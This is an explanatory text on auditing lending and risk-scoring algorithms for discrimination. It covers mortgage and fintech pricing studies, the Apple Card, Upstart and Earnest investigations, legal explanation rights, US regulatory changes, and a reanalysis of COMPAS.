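Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, merged three data sources to compare both the interest rates and the discount points that borrowers paid. Interest rates and risk variables came from the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages for less wealthy borrowers, and covered loans made in 2014 and 2015. Race came from HMDA data, and discount points came from a pricing platform. Black and Hispanic borrowers paid interest rates 8 and 10 basis points higher, respectively, than white borrowers. After controls for credit score, location,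 week and lender, the difference was 2 to 3 basis points, and lower upfront costs offset it. Lenders offered all groups the same trade-off between interest rates and discount points.

Bhutta and Hizmo therefore argue that the early version of Bartlett and colleagues' study could not establish discrimination, because it did not observe discount points. But they also found that lenders earned about $130 more on a loan to a Black borrower, because Black borrowers more often took loans with high rates and low upfront costs, which are more profitable. Bhutta and Hizmo suspect that these borrowers were short of cash, but cannot rule out that lenders steered them toward such loans.

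Later figures from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a banking regulator, suggest that counting upfront costs does not always eliminate the gap. The figures combine interest with discount points and lender credits, according to National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist*. On a 30-year loan of $200,000, Black borrowers paid $1,583 more than similar white borrowers if the loan had no FHA insurance, and $542 more if it did.

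### Confidential records with credit scores

Government researchers can use the confidential HMDA file, which includes credit scores and the recommendation of any underwriting software the lender used. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the FHA provide such software, which assesses the risk of a loan without using race or neighbourhood, though lenders can overrule it.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) used this file to study nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each group's refusal rate and that of white applicants.

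| Factors held constant | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Software's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommendation, credit score, debts, loan-to-value ratio, income, lender, place and other details | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

More than three-quarters of the gap for Black applicants disappears when the researchers account for most of the information the lender had. The fields available before 2018 explained little of it. Lenders refused 8% of white applicants, so a remaining gap of 2 points means that Black applicants' odds of refusal were about 1.3 times as high, compared with 1.8 times in The Markup's analysis. The two samples differ, but the industry was probably right that missing variables had inflated the gap. The journal article of the same title, by Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), also reports a remaining gap of 1 to 2 points. A well-known study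 of lending in the early 1990s, which also had detailed underwriting records, found a gap of about 8 points.

Even the confidential file leaves out some risk factors, such as savings. Bhutta and colleagues found that, among applicants who looked the same in the data, the software was 1.5 percentage points more likely to recommend against Black applicants than white applicants. The software did not use race, so its recommendations must have depended on factors missing from the file.

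Bhutta and colleagues then tested whether unseen factors could explain the remaining gap in lenders' decisions. For each of the 100 largest lenders, they measured strictness by how often it refused white applicants with given characteristics. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps for Black applicants (a correlation of 0.63), while the least strict had gaps close to zero. A strict rule applied equally to everyone would produce this pattern if Black applicants were weaker on the unseen factors. The researchers conclude that even the 2-point gap overstates how often lenders treat equally qualified applicants differently.

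The evidence for this is good but indirect, and weaker for other groups. The correlation was just as strong for Asian applicants (0.65), although the software's recommendations for them barely differed from those for similar white applicants. Any unseen weakness would therefore have to involve things the software does not assess, such as whether an applicant can document their income.

How well an application is documented may depend on how the lender treats the applicant. Lenders often attributed the unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. In a survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have redone paperwork because of processing delays. If a lender gives some applicants less help with the paperwork, the resulting refusals will appear to have a neutral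 reason. Adding more variables to an audit can therefore hide unequal treatment as well as rule it out.

Bhutta and colleagues also found that, with credit scores and the software's recommendations included, the unexplained gap in refusals for Black applicants was about 2 points larger at fintech lenders than elsewhere. This undermines a finding in the early version of Bartlett and colleagues' study that algorithmic lenders, unlike face-to-face lenders, did not refuse minority applicants more often than comparable applicants.

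### Why default rates mislead

An auditor can look at how loans turned out without having to observe everything the lender knew. If a lender demands more of one group, that group's borrowers should default less often. R Street Institute's *Lenders Support, Advocates Slam Trump Housing Plan* reports that three think-tank researchers have proposed a legal defence based on this reasoning. Under their proposal, a lender could not be found to be discriminating if default outcomes did not differ significantly between a protected group and other borrowers.

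To see why this fails, suppose a lender knows every applicant's exact risk of default and approves anyone whose risk is below 10%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 2% risk | 800 | 400 |
| Applicants with an 8% risk | 200 | 600 |
| Default rate if the lender follows its rule | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Default rate if it approves only 100 of B's riskier applicants | 3.2% | 3.2% |

When the lender follows its rule, it treats everyone alike, but group B defaults more often because more of its members are close to the cutoff. An auditor who compared default rates might conclude that the lender favours B. In the last row, the lender refuses 500 people in B whom it would have approved had they been in A, and the default rates are equal, so the proposed defence would protect the lender in the case where it discriminates.

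Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. A default rate averages over all borrowers, but a difference in lending standards appears only among those near the cutoff.

### Comparing profits instead

The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the profits on loans to different groups. The test suits lenders that charge riskier borrowers more. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, loses everything when a borrower defaults, and wants an expected return of 8% on every loan. It must charge 10.2% interest to a borrower with a 2% risk of default and 17.4% to one with an 8% risk. If its risk estimates are right, each group's average return will be close to 8%, however many risky borrowers the group contains.

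Suppose the lender estimates some borrowers' risk at 8% when it is really 10%. It still charges them 17.4%, so its expected return on their loans falls to 5.7%. These borrowers are paying too little for their actual risk. An unusually high return would suggest that a group was paying too much.

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, applied this test to a large US fintech platform that makes unsecured personal loans. Software makes all its approval and pricing decisions. The platform gave the researchers records of 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, including monthly repayments and every variable it had used to estimate risk, but withheld the risk score its model calculated from those variables.

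The researchers combined the repayments on all loans in each group and calculated the internal rate of return, the annual rate at which the present value of the repayments equals the amount lent. The annual percentage rate (APR) in the table is the price of the loan.

| Borrowers | Default rate | Average APR | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
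| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |

Black borrowers paid APRs 0.8 points higher than white borrowers, but these higher rates did not fully cover the higher losses on their loans. The platform therefore charged them less, relative to their risk, than it charged other groups. An auditor who saw only the APRs, and not the returns, might have concluded that it overcharged them. Women paid almost the same rates as men although they defaulted less often, so they overpaid relative to their risk.

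### Checking other explanations for the profit gap

The platform's aversion to risk does not explain the gap. The platform aims for a higher return on riskier loans, and it had set some of its highest target returns for Black borrowers and men, who were among the riskiest groups. Differences in risk should therefore have made loans to these groups slightly more profitable.

Borrowers' choices could also affect returns. If Black applicants and men were better at shopping around, they might have accepted only loans that were cheap for their level of risk. To test this, Coots and colleagues used a separate set of applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested. Estimated returns were still lower for Black borrowers and for men. The estimate involves some extrapolation because nobody knows how applicants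 who turned down a loan would have repaid it.

The remaining explanation was that the platform misjudged risk. The researchers could not check this directly without the platform's score, so they trained their own model to predict default from the same variables, leaving out race and gender as the platform does. Their model was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but it clearly underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women.

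The platform's own model might differ from this reconstruction, so they also used the APR as a stand-in for the missing score. The platform charges a higher APR when it predicts more risk. At any given APR, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. This is good evidence that the platform's own model made similar errors. A regulator could repeat the check without seeing any model.

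The cause of the errors is unclear. Coots and colleagues suggest that groups may differ in ways the permitted variables don't capture, such as whether relatives can help with a payment. Borrowers also repaid much of the 2019 lending during the pandemic. If the pandemic affected groups differently, some of the gap could reflect events that no lender could have predicted. Repeating the audit on loans from other years would help to show whether it did.

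### A remedy that the law forbids

The researchers then trained a second model that used race and gender. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with the AUROC rising from 0.665 to 0.667, but the new model was well calibrated for every group, which an auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed.

Coots and colleagues estimate that, under the second model, approval rates would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men. They would rise by 1.5 points for women and about 1 point for other racial groups. Average APRs would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men.

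A US lender could not legally use this model, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans using race and sex in credit decisions. Congress wrote the ban when loan officers used their own discretion, and ignoring these characteristics was an obvious way to make their decisions fairer. With a statistical model, the same ban can leave errors that affect whole groups uncorrected. The platform could look for other variables that would correct the errors, but nobody knows which ones would work or whether it could collect them.

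The result puts two ideas of fairness in conflict. If fairness means charging equally risky people the same price, the platform should use race and gender, but under a definition that requires ignoring those characteristics, women will continue to pay too much for their risk.

### Inferring race and gender

US lenders generally may not ask applicants for personal loans about their race or gender, so the platform had to infer both. It estimated gender from first names, and it estimated race from surnames and addresses using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

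BISG starts with the racial make-up of people who share the borrower's surname and adjusts it for where the borrower lives. Suppose 60% of people with the borrower's surname are white and 40% are Black. The borrower's neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 of the country's white residents and four in 10,000 of its Black residents. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black, so the probability that the borrower is Black is 1.6/(0.6 + 1.6), or 73%. The main analysis would count 73% of this borrower's loan towards the results for Black borrowers and 27% towards those for white borrowers.

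Misclassifying borrowers' race mixes the groups, which usually makes differences between them look smaller. Suppose the true returns are 7% on loans to Black borrowers and 9% on loans to white borrowers. If 25% of the lending that an auditor classifies as Black went to white borrowers, and 5% of the lending classified as white went to Black borrowers, the measured returns are 7.5% and 8.9%. The gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.4. Coots and colleagues accept that the racial gaps they report may be underestimates for this reason.

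The measured gap could also be too large if Black borrowers in mostly Black neighbourhoods, whom BISG is more likely to identify, default more often than Black borrowers elsewhere. The estimates also contain information about neighbourhoods, which may partly explain why the model that used race improved.

The researchers repeated their analysis after assigning each borrower to the most likely group and got similar results. The choice of weighting therefore made little difference, but both analyses used the same probabilities, so comparing them cannot reveal errors in those probabilities. The platform had no estimate of race for 14.6% of the loans and none of gender for 17.0%.

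Mortgage lenders do collect race directly, but it was missing for 13% of applications in the data that Bhutta and colleagues used. Lenders refused 15% of these applications, almost twice the rate for white applicants.

### What a regulator would need to repeat the audit

The profit test's main weakness is that it covers only people who got a loan. A lender could refuse half of its Black applicants at random, charge the rest correctly for their risk, and still pass the test. Coots and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to pricing. The platform also gave them data on refused applicants, but nobody can observe whether those people would have repaid.

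Loan records also leave out people whom lenders discourage from applying. Bhutta and colleagues looked for this by comparing the numbers of mortgage applications and credit checks that lenders had run on existing mortgage borrowers. They found no consistent sign that lenders discouraged minority borrowers more than others, but the credit-check data excluded people seeking a first mortgage.

For the basic test of loan pricing, a regulator needs only each loan's payments and the borrower's group. Further checks require a few more records.

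| What the regulator wants to check | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Whether returns differ between groups | The amount of each loan, the dates and amounts of repayments, and borrowers' groups (or names and addresses from which to infer them) |
| Whether aversion to risk explains the difference | The same repayment records, from which to calculate default rates |
| Whether the lender misjudges a group's risk | The same, plus the APR of each loan |
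| Whether borrowers' shopping explains the difference | The same, plus risk variables, applications and initial offers, including offers that applicants declined |
| Whether approval decisions are fair | All applications, including refusals, with the risk variables that the lender used |

The first three checks use repayment and pricing records that any lender should already have, and they require neither the lender's model nor its risk variables. A regulator could run these checks routinely on every large lender and demand the risk score, which the platform withheld in this case, only where returns differed.

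## Investigations and supervision of lenders

Researchers who audit lenders mostly rely on records that lenders publish or volunteer, but officials can demand more. A state regulator can order a lender to hand over applications, written policies and internal messages, and bank examiners can ask how a model performed in the bank's own tests. Most of this work stays confidential, but a few inquiries have ended in public reports or settlements.

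### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple replied that he, too, had received far better terms than his wife. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the card's limits, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. The New York State Department of Financial Services then investigated whether the bank discriminated against women, as its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes.

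The department read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Using regression, it found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained, and every time the bank could name the factors, such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments. The department found no evidence of intentional discrimination or disparate impact.

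The data set was large enough to reveal a very small gap. Even if only a fifth of the applicants were women, the margin of error on a simple difference in approval rates would be at most 0.4 percentage points. The choice of factors to hold constant matters more than the amount of data. Suppose a bank gives a $10,000 limit to applicants with a mortgage in their own name and $5,000 to everyone else, and 60% of men but only 40% of women have such a mortgage. Men's limits then average $8,000 and women's $7,000, yet a regression that holds mortgages constant finds no gap. Whether the $1,000 difference is justified depends on how much the mortgage helps to predict repayment, and on whether the bank could predict repayment as well without it.

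The example is plausible, because the department found couples in which only one spouse was named on the mortgage. Its report does not state which factors the department held constant, how large the gap was before it did so, or how it determined applicants' sex. Outsiders therefore have to trust the department's judgement on the part of its finding that is most open to dispute.

The department did criticise the bank's lack of transparency. US law requires a lender to give reasons only when it refuses credit, so a woman who was approved with a very low limit was not entitled to any. A customer service agent could not explain why the entrepreneur's limit differed from his wife's, and the bank made customers wait six months before they could appeal. Many of the couples who complained believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms, but their individual credit histories differed.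 Individual explanations would probably have settled many of these complaints without a 16-month inquiry.

During the inquiry the bank dropped the waiting period and published a list of the data it uses. It also started a programme that gives some refused applicants step-by-step instructions for qualifying. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by March 2021, and the bank had approved nearly 5,000 of them.

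### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs an online lending platform whose machine learning model considers applicants' education and credit records. In February 2020, an advocacy group called the Student Borrower Protection Center reported that borrowers who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed the finding. In December 2020, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax test the model as an independent monitor. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last of the firm's four public reports. The monitor's access came from this agreement, not from any legal power.

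Upstart was also reporting to a federal regulator, the CFPB, which required technical documentation, advance notice of significant changes to the model, reports on how its performance and customers changed over time, and tests of adverse impact and accuracy by group.

The monitor first looked for close proxies, meaning inputs that help predict repayment solely or largely because they are correlated with a protected characteristic. It found no likely proxies for race, national origin or sex. Some inputs could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitor found no evidence that this was the main reason they helped predict repayment. It tested inputs one at a time, so it could not rule out that the model combined several harmless inputs into a proxy.

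Unlike the Apple Card inquiry, Relman Colfax's test for disparate impact compared approval rates without adjusting for creditworthiness. It found a significant gap for Black applicants, which Relman Colfax treated as a reason to search for a less discriminatory model, not as a violation in itself. Its threshold for such a search was an adverse impact ratio below 0.90, stricter than the four-fifths rule in employment. Under this approach, the $1,000 gap in the mortgage example would count, and the lender would have to find out whether it could avoid the gap.

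The monitor searched for alternative models by trying different combinations of inputs and settings. It would not recommend one that failed ordinary validation or created a significant new gap for another group. It found a model that would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants. But Upstart had updated its own model by then, so the monitor recommended a procedure for future updates instead of a replacement.

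Upstart accepted most of the procedure. It now tests for disparate impact before every update and searches for alternatives when the ratio falls below 0.90. Because of the operational cost, it uses its newest search method, a form of adversarial debiasing, mainly when the ratio is below 0.80.

Before testing began, it had also switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' average income. It adjusts these incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group have, as a group, the same average as other colleges. If graduates of one of these colleges earn 10% more than the group's average, the model treats that college as 10% above the average for all colleges.

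### How much accuracy a fairer model may lose

The parties' agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), required the monitor to look for alternative models that "maintain the Model's predictiveness". The parties could not agree on when an alternative is accurate enough, which was in effect a dispute about what that phrase requires.

As a hypothetical example, suppose Upstart's current model scores 0.800 on a measure of accuracy, with an uncertainty range of 0.790 to 0.810, and an alternative with a smaller approval gap scores 0.796. Under the monitor's rule, the alternative is acceptable because its score falls within the current model's range. Upstart instead compares the two models directly. Because both models tend to make mistakes on the same borrowers, much of the random variation cancels out, and Upstart might find that the alternative is worse by 0.004, give or take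 0.002. It would then reject the alternative.

Upstart's comparison is the better test of whether the alternative is less accurate, but it does not show whether the loss is large enough to notice. Developers tune the current model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure, so an alternative will usually score at least slightly lower. Relman Colfax warns that a lender insisting on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, however elaborate its testing.

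The monitor's rule also has a weakness if the range reflects only the limited number of test cases. The range then narrows as a lender collects more data, so a large lender could reject an alternative that a small one would have to accept. It seems better to use the lender's own tolerance for error, as some lenders already do. If they would not rebuild a model whose performance had dropped by 5% on newer data, they also accept a less discriminatory alternative that performs up to 5% worse.

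Upstart argued that it cannot accept such tolerance, because outside lenders and investors supply its capital and are very sensitive to accuracy. But the monitor found that a less discriminatory model would predict default almost exactly as well as the current one. The measurable loss of accuracy arose when the model also had to predict early repayment, which affects investors' returns. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart. Upstart maintains that its own standard can still reduce disparities substantially, a claim the monitor did not verify before its work ended in March 2024.

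### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its use of AI models and other lending practices, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). The settlement, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the state's allegations, which Earnest denies and no court has ruled on.

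Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, a federal measure of how often a college's borrowers default. Two applicants with the same income and clean credit record could therefore receive different scores because borrowers from one applicant's college had defaulted more often. The state alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, though the settlement does not give the size of the difference. Under a separate rule, in place until June 2023, Earnest also refused every applicant who had neither US citizenship nor a green card.

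Much of the other evidence came from documents. Underwriters could overrule the model until 2018. In internal messages, they expressed uncertainty about whether to approve applications and discussed one another's biases. Earnest's policy had five pages of factors for them to consider but did not explain how to weigh them. The state alleged that Earnest designed a later model partly or wholly to replicate the underwriters' decisions. Another policy required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received any.

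An auditor with only black-box access could not have learned any of this. Experiments on auditing have rarely tested outside-the-box access, but it supplied most of the published evidence here. It also revealed causes that loan records alone could not, such as the lack of any testing for disparate impact.

Under the settlement, Earnest may not use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in any model. It must test its models every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also keep an inventory of its models that includes their training data, parameters, dates of use and test results. For each application, it has to keep:

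- the inputs and the model's prediction
- how Earnest used the prediction, and whether it approved the loan
- the price it offered
- the borrower's repayment history, if the applicant took the loan

The state can request the raw data and could use it to repeat most of the checks that researchers ran on a fintech platform's personal loans. The data does not include applicants' race, so Earnest or the state would have to infer it, probably from names and addresses.

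The ban on two inputs may achieve less than the testing, because dropping inputs barely reduced disparities in the FinRegLab experiments. The ban also came almost eight years after Earnest stopped using the Cohort Default Rate.

### How these cases came to light

Nobody can estimate from such cases how common discrimination is among lenders. The Apple Card inquiry began with complaints from well-connected people. The department noted that those who complained had generally found it easy to get credit and were surprised by a refusal or a low limit. People who are used to being refused may be less likely to complain, so inquiries that start from complaints can miss the lenders that treat them worst.

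Upstart was also unusual because it let the monitor publish findings about its model. Relman Colfax suspects many other companies would have declined. A lender that expects bad results has the most reason to refuse, so voluntary audits probably make the industry look better than it is. Published enforcement cases have the opposite bias, since officials usually bring them only when they think they have found a violation. The New York regulator also examines state-chartered banks routinely, which avoids some of this selection. It reported finding improper practices at other institutions in the year before its Apple Card report, but did not name the institutions or say how many it had examined.

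A single case can show what kinds of failure happen and which records expose them. If the state described Earnest's documents accurately, they show that a lender can use models for years without testing them for disparate impact. A finding of no discrimination supports a narrower conclusion. The Apple Card finding, for example, does not cover later versions of the bank's model, because the data end with the first complaints in November 2019.

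### What a refused applicant can check

Most refused applicants will never have their case investigated. In the US, they receive an adverse action notice, which must state the specific principal reasons for the refusal. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose the score and the bureau that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the bureau's report and dispute any errors.

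Suppose the lender from the first section refuses an applicant who earns $4,200 a month and pays $1,400 a month on existing debts. The notice might contain three items.

| The notice states | The applicant can check | The applicant cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Debts too high in relation to income | Whether debts really are high: $1,400 is 33% of $4,200 | The lender's limit, or the figures it used |
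| Late payment on another loan | Whether the credit report shows a late payment, and whether it happened | How much the late payment mattered |
| Credit score of 640 from a named bureau | Whether the report behind the score contains errors | How the lender's own model used the score |

The applicant may think a ratio of 33% is too low to justify a refusal. If they ask the lender to check again, it might find that someone mistyped the income as $2,400, which raised the ratio to 58%. The notice would then have helped expose the error, although the applicant had to guess that something was wrong.

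Even this limited check works only if the reasons are true. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest's employees had to choose reasons from a drop-down menu that at times left out some of the educational inputs in the company's models. When the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached its decision.

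An applicant who received a false reason might spend a year paying down debts that had not caused the refusal. They would be unlikely to discover this, because a false reason can look as plausible as a true one. The settlement therefore requires Earnest to use interpretable models and to have a way of validating each reason on each notice. A regulator can check a sample of notices against the inputs and predictions that Earnest must now keep.

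### Explanations under European law

European applicants can ask for more than a list of reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy enough, using an automated assessment.

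The court held that a scored person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result could be sufficient. The applicant in the example might be told that the lender would have approved the loan if their recorded income had been $600 higher. This gives the applicant a figure to compare with their payslip, which the US notice does not.

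Such statements are easy to produce for a simple scorecard but harder for complex models. In tests of explanation tools on complex models, reversing a refusal often required changing dozens of inputs. The court's standard may therefore encourage companies to use simpler models, although it does not require them to.

Companies often refuse to explain their scores by claiming that the method is a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot impose a blanket exclusion of trade secrets from the right of access. An independent body can therefore examine the method even if the applicant never sees it.

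The ruling does not bind British courts, though they may consider it. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates consumer lending in Britain, published a review of AI in retail finance in mid-2026, after members of Parliament criticised regulators.

### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

The monitor's tests of Upstart, and part of the state's case against Earnest, relied on the test for disparate impact. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the CFPB published a rule on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July, deleting that test from Regulation B, where it was called the "effects test". Lenders still may not use a neutral criterion as a proxy if they designed or applied it intending to favour or harm a protected group.

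The agency reasons that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never authorised claims based on effects alone. The Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, but it has no wording like the Fair Housing Act's ban on making a home unavailable on those grounds. The Supreme Court relied partly on that wording, which concerns results, when it allowed disparate impact claims in housing in 2015.

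Critics of the change reasonably point out that when Congress expanded the Act in 1976, a Senate committee wrote that Supreme Court cases on discriminatory effects in employment should guide how courts apply it. They also argue that intent is a poor test for statistical models, because a model can come to rely on an input that disadvantages a group without anyone having chosen it for that purpose. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so a court could still decide that the Act covers disparate impact.

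Disparate impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under some states' laws. The change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans, student loans and personal loans in states without such laws. Massachusetts brought its case under its own consumer protection law, but argued partly that Earnest broke that law by violating the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It also alleged that using the Cohort Default Rate was unfair in itself, an argument that does not depend on Regulation B.

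The change also affects which disclosures are useful. An investigator looking for disparate impact can start with decisions and applicants' groups. Proving intent requires knowing why the lender chose an input, and the evidence is usually in emails, policies and development records. Only someone with the power to demand those documents is likely to see them. Lenders also have less reason to measure gaps between groups or search for fairer models when federal rules no longer penalise disparate impact, and a record of a known gap could be used against them in a state that still penalises it.

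The same rule limits some of the remedies lenders can offer. Upstart had proposed offering lower rates based on applicants' neighbourhoods through a special-purpose credit programme, a legal arrangement for extending credit to disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for such programmes. According to Cooley, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, has also removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair lending examinations.

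### Model validation at banks

Bank supervisors have a separate reason to look at lending models, because a bank that misjudges risk can lose money or fail. From 2011, federal guidance advised banks to have models validated by people independent of those who built them. Validators check whether a model's design makes sense, monitor how it performs in use, and compare its predictions with what happened.

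If the lender from the first section predicted that 9.3% of its next 540 borrowers would default and 14% did, a validator could ask the developers to find the cause. Were the prediction accurate, a rate that high would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Comparing predicted and actual defaults provides direct evidence of reliability, but the results normally go to the bank's management and examiners, not to the public. A model can also pass validation and still have a large approval gap.

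On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new version keeps the main elements of validation but is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for not following it. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance.

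The new guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI, because the agencies consider them novel and fast-changing. It also does not cover fixed rules that have no basis in statistical or economic theory. This would probably exclude a rule like Earnest's automatic refusal of people without green cards, even if a bank used it, but such a rule can affect applicants more than any score. The agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, according to the OCC (2026).

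### The OCC's framework for AI

In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who assess how banks use AI. The title follows a recent executive order that uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence. The framework covers agentic systems and uses such as credit decisions. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it is only a resource for examiners and sets no expectations for banks.

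Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's six parts: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to collect applicants' documents and refuse those who do not qualify. An examiner could ask what the bank allows the agent to do, what happens if it wrongly refuses someone, and whether an employee reviews each refusal or only monitors the system. The examiner could also ask whether the bank checks for rare but serious failures as well as measuring average performance. Records that answered these questions would be very useful for assessing reliability, but the framework describes nearly all of these measures as things a bank "may" do.

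Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework later that month. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group said the framework does not address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. It also said the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

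The complaint about fair lending seems largely right. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the framework lists explainability among the factors in classifying risk and says that opaque systems can make outcomes harder to explain and violations harder to detect. The parts summarised include no test for gaps between groups. The complaint about boards is only partly right, because the framework mentions that boards and senior managers may assign responsibility for AI. The charge of inconsistency has some basis. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk or require banks to define a separate risk appetite for it, yet the framework suggests that a board may set one.

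Better Markets has also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. Lenders already owe refused applicants specific reasons, whatever technology they use, so the first demand would most help people who receive credit on poor terms, like the women with low Apple Card limits. Independent audits would be a larger change because an auditor could compare the reasons on a bank's notices with its model's decisions. Applicants may not make this comparison, and the current framework does not guarantee that an examiner will.

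## Audits of systems in justice, health and welfare

Courts, hospitals and welfare offices often buy their models from a company but keep their own records of the people they score. This sometimes lets outsiders audit the systems without the developer's cooperation. In five well-known cases, a public body or a hospital supplied the evidence, which ranged from a list of scores to a complete model.

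### COMPAS: scores and court records

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how ProPublica used Florida's strong open-records laws to study COMPAS without access to the model. The Broward County sheriff gave ProPublica the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and looked up each one in the county's criminal records by name and date of birth. A check of 400 cases found matching errors in 3.75% of them.

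COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated a medium or high score (5 or more) as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Share of these with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Share of these with a low score | 28% | 48% |
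| Reoffending rate among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffending rate among those with a low score | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on differences in error rates (45% against 23%, and 28% against 48%). Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both races, and the last two rows largely support this. If anything, the scores slightly understated the risk for Black defendants. Three other researchers reanalysed the data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race, according to CJI, a criminal justice institute where one of them worked. Both sides' figures can be right, because these measures conflict whenever groups reoffend at different rates.

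Overall accuracy would not have revealed the difference in errors between races, because COMPAS ranked pairs of defendants by risk correctly about 62% of the time for both races. ProPublica needed each person's score, race and later arrests to find the difference.

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a mistake in ProPublica's data by plotting how many defendants had been scored on each date. The criminal records ended in April 2016, so anyone scored after April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica kept these people only if they had a new arrest, which made reoffending look more common than it was.

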